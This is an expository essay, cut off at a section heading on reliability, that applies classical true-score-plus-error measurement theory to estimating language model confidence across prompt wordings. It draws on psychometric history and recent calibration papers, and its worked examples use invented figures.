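# True-Score-Plus-Error Measurement Models Applied to Language Model Confidence

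## Background: how a model's confidence is read and why the prompt matters

True-score-plus-error models treat a measurement as the sum of a true value, which belongs to the thing being measured, and an error, which comes from how someone measured it. Astronomers used these models when they averaged their observations, and psychologists later applied them to examination marks and intelligence tests. They are now relevant to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often want to know how confident a language model is in a claim, but the number they get changes when they reword the question. If each number is a true value plus an error, averaging over many wordings should give a better estimate of the true value.

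That true value would be a credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A researcher has only a set of readings, each of which is one confidence number from one model with one prompt.

### Prompts, tokens and sampling

A prompt is the text a person gives the model. The model processes text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and runs the model again. In an example from Keeling and Street (2024), *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the prompt is "Who directed Fight Club?", and the first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different replies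 on different runs, and the resulting variation in confidence is repeat noise.

The user also controls how far the lottery favours the likeliest tokens, through a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score $x_k$ for each token $k$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities .80 and .20 at $T=1$. At $T=2$ the same raw scores give .67 and .33. Nothing inside the model has changed, so a confidence figure that depends on $T$ partly reflects the user's choice. Keeling and Street suggest that the value used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary.

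### Three ways to read confidence

The simplest method, called verbalized confidence, is to ask the model. A researcher sends the prompt "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model replies "75%", and the researcher records a confidence of .75. In a common variant, the researcher asks for a single reply containing both an answer and the probability that it is correct.

Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies, rather than from the confidence it states. The researcher writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability of the token "True". The calculation is harder with a yes-or-no question, because "Yes", "yes" and "sure" all affirm the claim. One method is to divide the total probability of the affirmative tokens by the total for affirmative and negative tokens. If the affirmative tokens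 have probability .60, the negative ones .20 and everything else .20, the model's confidence is .60/.80 = .75. Keeling and Street object that "everything else" includes replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and that there is no obvious rule for combining a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably".

For answers several tokens long, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. For two tokens with probabilities .9 and .4, the product is .36 and the geometric mean is its square root, .60. Token probabilities can also be applied to the confidence figure the model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that stops the reply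 just after "0." and takes the probabilities of the ten possible next digits. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 7 stands for .75 and 8 for .85. If 7 has probability .6 and 8 has .4, the reading is .6 × .75 + .4 × .85 = .79.

The remaining method measures how often a model gives the same answer when a researcher asks it the same question many times. If "David Fincher" comes back in 95 of 100 runs, the confidence reading is .95. If it comes back in 40, with Sofia Coppola in 35 and Quentin Tarantino in 25, the reading is .40. The method works without token probabilities, which companies do not always release, but the researcher must decide which answers count as the same. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exact matching of short answers would miss agreement between different phrasings of one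 answer.

All three methods have many versions. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 widely used versions: ten use token probabilities, thirteen use agreement and four use the model's own statement. After choosing a model and a proposition, a researcher therefore still has to choose a method before having any numbers to average, and two methods can give different numbers from the same model.

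### Why the wording matters

Each of these methods starts from a prompt, and the model's probabilities depend on all the text in it. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" ask the same thing, yet a model can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Keeling and Street observe that there is no good reason to equate credence with the reading from one of these prompts rather than the other.

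The prompt can have a large effect on measured confidence. Kim and Kang held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before those answers. Average token confidence rose from .149 after a bare question to .732 after a prompt that asked for a guess and its probability. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since the models had originally produced those answers under the second prompt.

A prompt is only partly like a psychological questionnaire. A questionnaire is an instrument separate from its respondent, and a badly worded question leaves the respondent more or less unchanged. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), on psychological testing of language models, argues that a prompt both contains the question and helps determine what sort of respondent answers it, because the model conditions on the instructions, the item and the response options all at once. As a result, no part of the input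 carries only what the researcher wants to measure.

### Six readings of one proposition

In this invented example, a researcher puts one proposition to a model in six prompts. Three are neutral, such as "Is it true that …?", and three lead towards agreement, such as "It is well known that …, isn't it?" The table gives each reading as a probability and in log-odds.

| Prompt | Wording | Log-odds | Probability |
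|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | 0.2 | .55 |
| 2 | neutral | 0.4 | .60 |
| 3 | neutral | 0.6 | .65 |
| 4 | leading | 1.2 | .77 |
| 5 | leading | 1.4 | .80 |
| 6 | leading | 1.6 | .83 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. For $p = .80$, the odds are .80/.20 = 4 and the log-odds are about 1.39. A probability of .50 has log-odds of 0, and .20 has log-odds of about −1.39. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes them convenient for a model that adds errors to values. Adding an error of .10 to a probability of .95 gives 1.05, which is not a probability, whereas any sum of log-odds converts back to a number between 0 and 1.

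The mean reading is (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4 for the neutral prompts, 1.4 for the leading prompts, and 0.9 for all six.

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The neutral readings lie 0.2 below, at, and 0.2 above their mean, so their variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.027. The leading readings have the same variance around their own mean. The variance of all six readings together is about 0.277, roughly ten times as large, and nearly all of the increase comes from the gap between the two kinds of wording.

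Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. We compute it by multiplying each item's distance from the mean on one quantity by its distance from the mean on the other, then averaging the products. If we score a neutral prompt 0 and a leading prompt 1, the mean score is 0.5. Prompt 1 is 0.5 below the mean in wording and 0.7 below the mean in log-odds, which gives a product of 0.35. The six products are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, and their average is 0.25. The covariance is positive because leading wordings go with higher readings. It would be zero if the readings showed no such tendency.

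### The equation and the hope behind it

The model that licenses averaging is short:

$$\text{reading} = \text{true value} + \text{error}$$

If the true value is 0.4, the errors for the neutral prompts alone are −0.2, 0 and +0.2, which sum to zero. The average can be right even if no single reading is, because one prompt's overshoot offsets another's undershoot. This cancellation should become more reliable with more prompts, as long as the errors fall on both sides of zero and are not correlated.

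Engineers already average confidence across prompts. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, describes "prompt ensembles", in which the model answers a question and several rewordings of it and the confidence score is the plain average. The reasoning is that a firm answer should stay the same when the question is reworded, while an answer that depends on surface cues should vary. There is some evidence that averaging improves calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the claims it rates at .80 are true. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that sampling over paraphrases improves calibration on question-answering tasks, and *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), on models that control robots, finds that calibration error generally falls as more rewordings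 are averaged. But an average can become better calibrated without coming any closer to something the model believes. These studies also used rewordings meant to preserve meaning, not to lead the model to an answer.

Averaging would not remove the error if some prompts pushed the reading in one direction. If the true value is still 0.4 and we add the leading prompts, whose errors are +0.8, +1.0 and +1.2, the average error over all six prompts is +0.5. The average reading is then 0.9, a probability of .71. Adding more prompts of the same two kinds in equal numbers would not help, because the average would settle more firmly on 0.9.

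The six readings alone do not show which number, if any, is the model's credence. Choosing .60, the probability at the neutral mean, assumes that neutral wording is free of error and that the leading prompts spoiled the measurement. But training could have given the model a habit of hedging when it meets a plain question, in which case the neutral readings are too low and the credence is nearer .80. The arithmetic works just as well on that assumption, with errors that average −1.0 on the neutral prompts and zero on the leading ones. The overall figure of .71 uses all the data, but it falls between the two groups and matches no reading that the model gave. The model may also have no credence at all. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences but judge the present evidence inconclusive.

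### From astronomy to examination marks

Averaging observations was once controversial. Traub's *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* recounts that in 1755 the mathematician Thomas Simpson complained to the president of the Royal Society that some people of note still trusted one careful observation as much as the mean of many. In response, Simpson treated an observation as one of many that the same process might have produced, with a probability for each possible error. Carl Friedrich Gauss later derived the bell-shaped normal distribution while trying to prove that the mean of many observations is the most likely value of an unknown quantity, such as a feature of a planet's orbit.

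In September 1888, the economist and statistician Francis Edgeworth extended the theory of measurement error from astronomy to the mind in a talk to the British Association at Bath. He proposed treating the average verdict of competent critics as the true one and any departure from it as an error (Borsboom, 2005, *True scores*). His main example was the marking of student essays. He saw that the analogy with physical measurement was weakest when it came to checking the result. A shopkeeper who averages many rough weighings can check the result on a finer balance, but "in intellectual ponderation we have no atomic balance" (quoted in Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, *The History of Educational Measurement*). The mean of the rough measurements therefore has to serve as the true value, without verification.

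Two years later, in *Problems in Probabilities*, Edgeworth described experiments in which people's guesses could be checked. Ninety-six people estimated Edgeworth's weight, and their average was correct at 10 stone 11 pounds (151 pounds). Eighty people guessed how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a sovereign, a small gold coin. Half of them guessed above 50, but the right answer was 6. Edgeworth wanted to know whether guesses follow a stable pattern, and the banknote guesses did so tolerably well, apart from some wildly high ones. Both sets of guesses had a fairly steady centre, but only the guesses of Edgeworth's weight were centred on the right answer.

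Edgeworth also found a one-directional error in real marks. Two examiners had each marked 400 pieces of English composition, and one examiner's marks ran about 20 higher than the other's, against an average of 227. Edgeworth subtracted this constant difference, which astronomers called a "personal equation", reasoning that it raised every candidate's mark equally and did not change their order. That reasoning suits a competitive examination but not the measurement of credence, where the researcher wants to know the level. If every credence is shifted up by .20, so that .60 becomes .80, the propositions keep their order but the confidence in each is misstated.

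The psychologist Charles Spearman developed the idea into a working theory from 1904 onwards, with formulas to correct correlations for measurement error. Another psychologist, William Brown, objected that errors in mental tests are not random. Spearman replied in 1910 that the correction applied only to "accidental" errors, not "regular" ones, and that an investigator who found linked errors, as when someone is ill on the day of both tests, should design a better experiment. Melvin Novick gave the theory formal axioms in 1966, and Frederic Lord and Novick set it out at length in 1968. They defined a person's true score as an expected value, the average that the person's observed scores would approach if the test were repeated endlessly.

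## Defining a true credence as an average over prompts

Lord and Novick's definition carries over to a language model if a proposition takes the place of the person and a confidence reading takes the place of the test score. Fix the model, a proposition $i$ and a procedure for getting a reading. Now imagine repeating the procedure endlessly under identical conditions, with no repetition affecting the next. The reading $X_i$ varies at random, and its expected value $\mathbb{E}(X_i)$ is the average of the possible readings, each weighted by its probability. This expected value is the true score $t_i$, and the error $e_i$ is whatever remains of a reading once we subtract it:

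$$t_i = \mathbb{E}(X_i), \qquad e_i = X_i - t_i$$

Rearranging gives reading = true score + error. In a research report on measurement models, Brennan calls this equation deceptively simple because neither term on the right-hand side is observable.

### Why the errors average to zero

The average error follows from the definition in one line:

$$\mathbb{E}(e_i) = \mathbb{E}(X_i) - t_i = t_i - t_i = 0$$

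Errors are also uncorrelated with true scores across propositions. For any one proposition, $t_i$ is constant and the error $e_i$ averages zero over repetitions, so the product $t_i e_i$ averages zero too. The product therefore averages zero over all propositions, and since the mean error is also zero, their covariance is zero.

Suppose one proposition gives log-odds readings of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and another gives 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. The true scores are the averages, 0.4 and 1.4. The errors are −0.2, 0 and +0.2 for the first proposition, and −0.4, 0 and +0.4 for the second. The errors are larger for the proposition with the higher true score, but they average zero for both, so the true score doesn't predict whether a reading will be too high or too low. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* notes that classical test theory allows the spread of errors to differ from person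 to person.

Neither proof uses data. *The Axioms and Principal Results of Classical Test Theory* (Novick, 1965) derives the axioms from a rule for sampling people. It assumes little more than that a person's observed score is a random variable with a finite, positive variance.

Astronomers who averaged their readings of a planet's position assumed that the weather, unsteady instruments and many other small causes pushed the readings up as often as down. This assumption could have been false, but if it was true, the average was a good estimate of the planet's position. Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes how Lord and Novick instead defined the true score as the average and derived from this definition that errors average zero. This made the zero mean a necessary truth, whereas for the astronomers it was a hypothesis about the world.

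A bias shared by every repetition therefore does not count as error. If the procedure raises every reading by $b$, the expected value also rises by $b$, and the error is $(X_i + b) - (t_i + b) = X_i - t_i$, the same as before. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy gives a 70-kilogram person a true score of 72. Likewise, a researcher who uses only the three leading prompts from the running example gets a true score of 1.4 and errors of −0.2, 0 and +0.2, the same errors that the neutral prompts have around their mean of 0.4.

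By the same reasoning, every procedure has a true score, even a meaningless one. Borsboom imagines a test made up of "I would like to be a military leader", an arithmetic problem and "I am over six feet tall", with the total multiplied by the number of letters in the person's name. Each person would have a true score on it, and the test would probably be very reliable, because scores would vary much more between people than between occasions. Borsboom opens his chapter on true scores with Philip Levy's 1969 remark that "nothing, not even real data, can contradict classical test theory". *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) calls the theory a tautology. It is largely untestable without further assumptions, such as equal error variances for all respondents.

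### Mr Brown and the model without a memory

The definition requires repetitions that do not affect each other, which people cannot provide because they remember earlier answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again, many times. Mr Brown is unsure, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, his true score is the probability that he says yes, and the proportion of yeses estimates it.

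*Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) points out that the Mr Brown story has a different purpose from most thought experiments in science. It supplies an imaginary series of independent trials, so that someone who thinks of probability as a long-run frequency can speak of the expected value of one person's score. The story doesn't support or refute a theory, whereas Galileo imagined a heavy object tied to a light one to refute Aristotle's theory of falling bodies.

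A language model comes close to meeting the conditions of the Mr Brown thought experiment. If it keeps no memory between calls, every call starts from the same weights (the numbers set during training) and the same text. A researcher can therefore carry out the experiment by asking "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" a thousand times and averaging the replies. The company running the model might update it halfway through, or the software might store earlier conversations, but a careful researcher can usually avoid both problems.

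Real repetitions also help with Borsboom's puzzle about what is supposed to differ each time Mr Brown is asked. If nothing differs, the randomness must be inherent in Mr Brown, as it is in quantum particles, which seems mysterious. If everything may differ, he might answer under water or with a changed personality, and influences that psychologists normally regard as systematic would count as random error. If only some things differ, someone must choose them, and that choice determines what counts as error. When nothing differs between repeated calls to a model, the randomness is not mysterious, because the software samples each token at random and this sampling produces the repeat noise.

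The true score also depends on the user's sampling settings, though. Temperature is one, and Keeling and Street discuss another, the sampling method. In top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps just enough of the most likely ones for their combined probability to reach a threshold $p$, and draws from those. Suppose a model would state 70% with probability .5, 80% with probability .3 and 90% with probability .2, and that each figure is a single token. If the software draws from all three, the true score is .5 × .70 + .3 × .80 + .2 × .90 = .77. If the threshold is close to zero, only the most likely figure remains, so the model states 70% every time and the true score is .70 with no error. This perfect agreement results from the setting and doesn't measure how firm the model's opinion is. Keeling and Street suggest a threshold of 1, which leaves the distribution learned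 in training unchanged.

Token confidence has almost no repeat noise under any sampling method, because the researcher looks up the probability of "True" instead of drawing a token. The same prompt gives the same number each time, apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, so a single reading is enough to get the true score for that prompt.

But it is the true score for that prompt only. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" have separate true scores. If the readings in the running example are token confidences, its six prompts have six true scores, from 0.2 to 1.6. Borsboom complains that the definition gives each person infinitely many true scores, one for every imaginable test. A model likewise has one for every imaginable prompt, and wiping its memory between calls does not reduce their number, because each wording has its own.

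### Choosing the prompt population

To get a single number for a proposition, the researcher has to let the prompt vary too. A repetition now consists of drawing a prompt at random from a prompt population, sending it and recording the reading. If prompt $j$ has weight $w_j$ in the population and a true score of $t_{ij}$ for proposition $i$, the true score of the proposition is

$$t_i = \sum_j w_j\, t_{ij}$$

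In the running example, the neutral prompts average 0.4 and the leading ones 1.4. If a share $s$ of the population is leading, the true score in log-odds is

$$t(s) = (1-s) \times 0.4 + s \times 1.4 = 0.4 + s$$

| Share of leading prompts | True score (log-odds) | "True credence" | Average error, neutral prompts | Average error, leading prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | .60 | 0 | none used |
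| 1/2 | 0.9 | .71 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | .80 | none used | 0 |

Only the researcher's choice of prompts changes between rows; the model and the proposition stay the same. The errors average zero for every value of $s$. Neutral prompts have an average error of $-s$ and make up a share $1-s$ of the population, while leading prompts have an average error of $1-s$ and make up a share $s$, so the overall average is $-s(1-s) + s(1-s) = 0$. The researcher therefore cannot identify the right mix by checking whether the errors cancel.

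*A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* shows that many different true-score variables can fit the same observed scores, and that Lord and Novick's is a special case. If the six prompts are used equally often, we can give the proposition a single true score of 0.9, with an error variance of about 0.277. We can also give it one true score for each kind of wording, 0.4 and 1.4, which reduces the error variance to about 0.027. Or we can treat each prompt's reading as a true score, which leaves no error. All three choices satisfy the equation and have errors that average zero.

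One way to choose the population of prompts is to list paraphrases and weight them equally, but then $s$ depends on who wrote the list. Another is to weight prompts by how often people use them. If one user in five asks about the proposition in a leading way, $s$ is 0.2, the true score is 0.6 and the probability is 0.65. Weighting by use summarises how confident the model sounds to its users, which may be what a company wants to know.

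The most natural option is to leave out the leading prompts, so that $s = 0$ and the answer is .60. The usual reason for leaving them out, that they distort the reading, requires a correct value that the reading should have matched, and the definition of a true score does not include one.

### True scores and construct scores

A researcher who worries about distortion is thinking of a construct score, which here is the model's credence itself. Lord and Novick used "platonic" for the view that the true score is the construct score. They rejected this view in general, but Borsboom quotes several textbooks and articles that teach it. He blames the word "true" for much of the confusion.

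He illustrates the difference with a medical example adapted from Lord and Novick. At the time, only an autopsy could establish for certain whether a patient had Alzheimer's disease. In the example, the construct score is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for patients without it. A hypothetical diagnostic test is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and negative for 70% of those without it, and its errors are purely random. A patient's true score is the expected test result, which is .80 for a patient with the disease and .30 for a patient without it.

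Averaging repeated tests would bring us closer to .80 and .30, but not to 1 and 0. If we measure errors from the construct score instead, they average −.20 for patients with the disease and +.30 for patients without it. These errors correlate with what we want to measure, which the theory rules out for errors around a true score. The same problem arises when a model is certain of a claim, because any wrong measurement of a credence of 1 must be too low.

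Borsboom describes a case in which the two scores coincide, which is the case the astronomers had in mind. The instrument measures the right attribute, the attribute is stable, the readings are continuous, and the deviations come from many independent causes. He says that no psychological procedure meets all these conditions. Language models do better on some of them, because their weights stay fixed and log-odds are continuous. In the running example, however, most of the deviation comes from one cause, the leading wording, and nobody has shown that any of the prompts measures a credence.

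A stable average over prompts would not show that the prompts elicit a single credence. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* shows that when test items are drawn at random from a large pool, reliability (the share of the variance in scores that is variance in true scores) approaches 1 as the test gets longer, however many different attributes the items measure. An average over hundreds of randomly drawn prompts could therefore be just as repeatable if the prompts elicit a mixture of unrelated habits as if they elicit one credence.

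### The charge of operationalism

Borsboom argues that anyone who identifies a psychological attribute with a true score is committed to operationalism. This doctrine, proposed by the physicist Percy Bridgman in 1927, holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. The true score fits the doctrine well because its definition mentions only a measurement procedure. It also inherits the doctrine's best-known problem. The Stanford–Binet and the Wechsler scale are intelligence tests that use different operations, so an operationalist has to say that they measure different things and cannot treat them as two ways of measuring intelligence.

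Defining a language model's credence as just the result of a procedure would remove the question that averaging was meant to answer. Suppose a true-or-false prompt gives a reading of .60, and a prompt that asks the model how confident it is gives .80. Under this definition, the two numbers conflict no more than a person's height and weight do, and it makes no sense to ask which is closer to what the model believes.

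One of Borsboom's objections is weaker for models than for people. He suggests that a true score is best understood as a disposition, like fragility. A fragile vase would break if dropped, and we can test this by dropping it. Mr Brown's disposition concerns what he would say after endless brainwashing, which nobody can test, so Borsboom considers it nearly useless for prediction. But a researcher can draw ten thousand prompts from a stated population, send them to a model and see whether the average settles at 0.9. A model's true score is therefore a real, testable disposition to produce certain readings, though this does not establish whether the model also has a credence of that size.

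### The average as a useful index

Some twenty years later, Borsboom co-wrote a defence of the classical approach, *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* (Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom, 2024). The paper argues for the old practice of adding up a person's item scores. (An average is this total divided by the number of items.) It presents classical test theory as a general theory of random error that makes very few assumptions, and it treats stories about how the scores arise, such as the brainwashing of Mr Brown, as unnecessary.

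Sijtsma and colleagues argue that a total score can be useful even if it does not measure a single underlying attribute. It can be an index, like the AEX, which summarises the Amsterdam stock exchange through the shares of 25 large companies. In their view, an index is justified if it can track or predict something people care about. They support this with a simulation of 500 people, each represented by a network of ten interacting parts. In such a network, a person's belief that organ donation is useful, their fear of it and their wish to become a donor could all influence one another directly, without a single attitude causing all three. Ranking the simulated people by a single observed total still gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the expected overall state of their networks. Sijtsma and colleagues describe the result as modest and speculative.

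An average over prompts could be an index in this sense, and the choice of $s$ would then depend on what the index is for. A company that wants to flag answers likely to be wrong should use whichever mix of prompts best predicts mistakes. Its predictive accuracy would be enough to justify a mix with, say, 30% leading prompts.

However, the defence supports the ranking of propositions better than the level of confidence in each. Much of the evidence that Sijtsma and colleagues review concerns order. Under a wide range of statistical models, people with higher totals tend to have more of the attribute. A ranking of propositions by average confidence might be just as dependable. But, as with Edgeworth's two examiners, a shift common to every proposition would make every level wrong without changing the ranking.

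### A true score tied to right answers

A researcher who needs the level could fix the true score by something other than the readings. Defays (2025), in *From a Measure of Confidence*, does this for people. His model has the familiar form:

$$c(g,\omega) = K(g) + E(g,\omega)$$

Here $c$ is the confidence a person states in their answer to question $g$ on occasion $\omega$, $K$ is the person's "level of knowledge" and $E$ is the error. The model is distinctive in defining $K$ by accuracy, so that among all the questions on which a person's level of knowledge is .70, the person gets 70% right. $K$ is therefore the confidence that a perfectly calibrated person would state. Because $K$ is not an average of repeated readings, the errors do not have to average to zero, and a person can be overconfident every time.

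Defays applied the model to 41 master's students who answered 60 general-knowledge questions, half about animal cries (such as whether a duck cackles) and half about capital cities. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and took the same test again two hours later. On the first test they were right 72% of the time, with an average confidence of 78%. When they kept an answer on the second test, they changed their confidence in it 45% of the time, but the average change was only about 1.5 percentage points. Averaging the two tests would have smoothed out much of the individual variation but left most of the overconfidence. That overconfidence is part of the true score under Lord and Novick's definition, but error under the definition Defays used.

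To estimate the errors, Defays assumes that whether an answer is right depends on the person's level of knowledge but not on how badly they misjudge that level. With six levels of confidence, this still leaves 35 unknowns and only 11 equations, so he has to restrict the pattern of errors. In the simplest version, people are never more than one step off (they might say 70% when their level is 80%), and the chance that they report their level correctly is the same at every level. The other three versions relax this by treating low and high levels differently, by treating the two ends of the scale differently from the middle, or by allowing jumps to 100%. At the 5% significance level, the simplest version was compatible with the data of 13 students and each of the others with 21 or 22. For three students, no version fitted even at the 1% level.

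This model makes predictions that can fail, unlike the bare equation of classical test theory. Defays fitted it to the first test alone and compared the results with the second. For questions that one student answered the same way both times, the model predicted that 74% of the confidence ratings would also be the same, and the actual figure was 84%. Students' tendency to jump to 100%, estimated from the first test, correlated at .77 with the jumps they made on the second. The model did less well for 25 students who seemed to fit the versions with one-step errors, as 13% of their repeated ratings were further apart than those versions allow. Defays warns that estimates from so few questions can be unstable.

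The definition of $K$ also needs an assumption. Without one, we could satisfy it for someone who gets 72% of all questions right by assigning a level of .72 to every question, which would give no information about any particular answer. Defays avoids this by assuming that people experience a limited number of distinct states of partial knowledge, one for each point on the confidence scale, though he concedes that this cannot always be true.

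Researchers could use the same approach on a language model, given enough questions with known answers. They might find that leading prompts overshoot the level of knowledge, that neutral prompts fall short of it, or both, which would be a finding about accuracy. If a model believes each claim in a class to degree .90 and only 60% of the claims are true, its level of knowledge is .60, and a method that recovers .60 has not measured the belief.

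### What a credence would have to be

Keeling and Street defend three claims about whether a language model has beliefs to measure. They first argue that scientists who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. On this account, a credence is a mental state that helps explain what the model does. The attribution cannot be shorthand for the probability of the next token, because scientists attribute confidence in all sorts of claims, not only claims about which word comes next. It also cannot be shorthand for a number that is merely useful, because many of these scientists say they want models to report their own uncertainty honestly. Some of them warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. Economists often use "credence" to mean a mathematical summary of consistent choices, but the scientists' evidence consists of stated confidence,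 repeated answers and token probabilities, not choices.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, since credences might be the best explanation of some of the models' abilities, such as navigating an environment described to them only in text. But a model might also do this by using statistical patterns in language. More direct evidence comes from probes, small networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true. Keeling and Street reply that a probe might be detecting something other than belief. For example, if a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions, a probe could succeed by detecting those. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

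Finally, they argue that current methods might fail to track credences even if models have them. A single stated confidence is one random sample from the model's possible replies, so it cannot directly indicate a credence. The distribution of many replies might be a better indicator, but nobody has described a mechanism that would make it reflect the credence. Token probabilities apply to words rather than propositions, and they change when the wording does.

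Keeling and Street briefly consider combining replies to many equivalent wordings, which is close to averaging over prompts. They say this would need its own theoretical reason to expect the combined result to reflect the credence. Lord and Novick's definition cannot provide that reason, because the average exists whether or not the model has a credence.

The support a researcher needs for saying that a model's true credence in a claim is .71 therefore depends on what they mean. If they mean the average reading over a stated prompt population, they must specify the prompts, their weights, the scale and the sampling settings. Anyone can then check the figure by drawing more prompts. If they mean the level of knowledge, they need a way to group the claim with others on which the model is in the same state, and evidence that about 71% of that group are true. If they mean a degree of belief,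 they need reason to think that the model has one, that the readings depend on it, and that the prompts have either no shared offset or one of known size. More readings from the same prompts would not reveal a shared offset, because every average would include it.

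## When different prompts count as repeated measurements

A researcher can treat different prompts as repeated measurements of one thing only if the true scores from one prompt have a fixed relation to the true scores from the others. Having a true score is not enough, because every set of prompts has one, even if the prompts are badly matched. Schools face the same problem when two classes take different exams in the same subject. The marks are comparable if the exams are equally hard, and still usable if one is harder by a known amount, but they are not comparable if one exam favours the pupils who would have come last on the other.

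### Four degrees of equivalence

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe four degrees of equivalence between test forms, and all four carry over to prompts. Take "Is it true that …?" as a reference prompt, and write $\tau_i$ (tau) for the true score of proposition $i$ on it. The reading from another prompt $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,\tau_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is an offset that prompt $j$ adds to every proposition, $b_j$ is a positive number that stretches or shrinks the differences between propositions, and $e_{ij}$ is an error that averages zero. Each degree of equivalence restricts this equation differently.

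Parallel prompts meet the strictest conditions. They have no offset ($a_j = 0$), no stretch ($b_j = 1$) and the same error variance as the reference prompt. "Is it correct that …?" might be parallel to "Is it true that …?". If so, the two prompts are interchangeable, and their readings have the same mean and variance over any large set of propositions.

Tau-equivalent prompts also have $a_j = 0$ and $b_j = 1$, but their error variances can differ. Suppose the researcher adds "Think it over before you answer" to the reference prompt. The model now writes a different chain of reasoning on each run, so its readings might scatter more widely around the same true score.

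Essentially tau-equivalent prompts can also have an offset $a_j$, so $X_{ij} = a_j + \tau_i + e_{ij}$. The leading prompt "It is well known that …, isn't it?" would fit this description if it raised the log-odds of every proposition by exactly 1.0, the gap between the neutral and leading averages in the running example.

Congeneric prompts can have both an offset and a stretch. If the researcher adds "Don't hedge" to the leading prompt, the model might also move its answers away from the middle of the scale, so that likely claims get higher readings and unlikely ones get lower.

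The table gives invented true scores, in log-odds, for three propositions. Proposition B is the one from the running example.

| Prompt | Relation to the reference prompt | True score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it true that …?" | itself | $\tau_i$ | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Is it correct that …?" | parallel | $\tau_i$ | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| "Is it true that …? Think it over before you answer." | tau-equivalent (more error) | $\tau_i$ | −1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
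| "It is well known that …, isn't it?" | essentially tau-equivalent | $1 + \tau_i$ | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| "It is well known that …, isn't it? Don't hedge." | congeneric | $1 + 1.5\,\tau_i$ | −0.5 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

In every row, the true scores correlate perfectly with those in the first row. Many prompts would fail even this loosest test. Suppose B is about a film and the others are not, and the researcher writes "As a film critic, do you agree that …?". If this prompt raises B's true score from 0.4 to 2.4 and leaves A and C unchanged, B now exceeds C, so no offset and positive stretch can turn the old true scores into the new ones.

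Whether two prompts are equivalent also depends on the scale. The leading prompt adds a constant 1.0 in log-odds, but in probabilities it raises A by .23 (from .27 to .50), B by .20 (from .60 to .80) and C by .07 (from .88 to .95). On the probability scale these two prompts are not even congeneric, because a straight line through the first two pairs of values misses the third. If two prompts fail an equivalence test on stated percentages, a researcher should therefore repeat the test in log-odds before concluding that the prompts measure different things.

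### Uncorrelated errors

The errors from different prompts must also be uncorrelated across propositions. Knowing that one prompt's measurement is too high for a proposition should not help predict whether another prompt's is too.

Repeat noise easily meets the condition that errors be independent, because the software makes separate random draws for separate calls. But a prompt's wording can also affect the model's confidence in particular propositions. "Is it correct that …?" might slightly raise confidence in claims about spelling, because the word "correct" so often appears near them. Under Lord and Novick's definition, this effect is part of the proposition's true score on that prompt. A researcher who wants a score that holds across prompts has to count it as error, and such errors are not necessarily independent. If half of the prompts contain the word "correct", half of them may share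 the same effect.

The condition matters because it lets researchers estimate the variance of true scores, which nobody can observe, from the covariance of readings, which anybody can compute. For two prompts $j$ and $k$,

$$\text{Cov}(X_j, X_k) = b_j b_k\,\sigma^2_\tau + \text{Cov}(e_j, e_k)$$

where $\sigma^2_\tau$ is the variance of the true scores across propositions. Offsets do not appear, since a constant does not vary. If the errors are uncorrelated, the last term is zero. If the prompts are also at least essentially tau-equivalent, both stretches are 1, and the covariance of the readings equals the variance of the true scores.

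### Reliability across a set of propositions

Reliability is the share of the variance in readings that comes from true scores:

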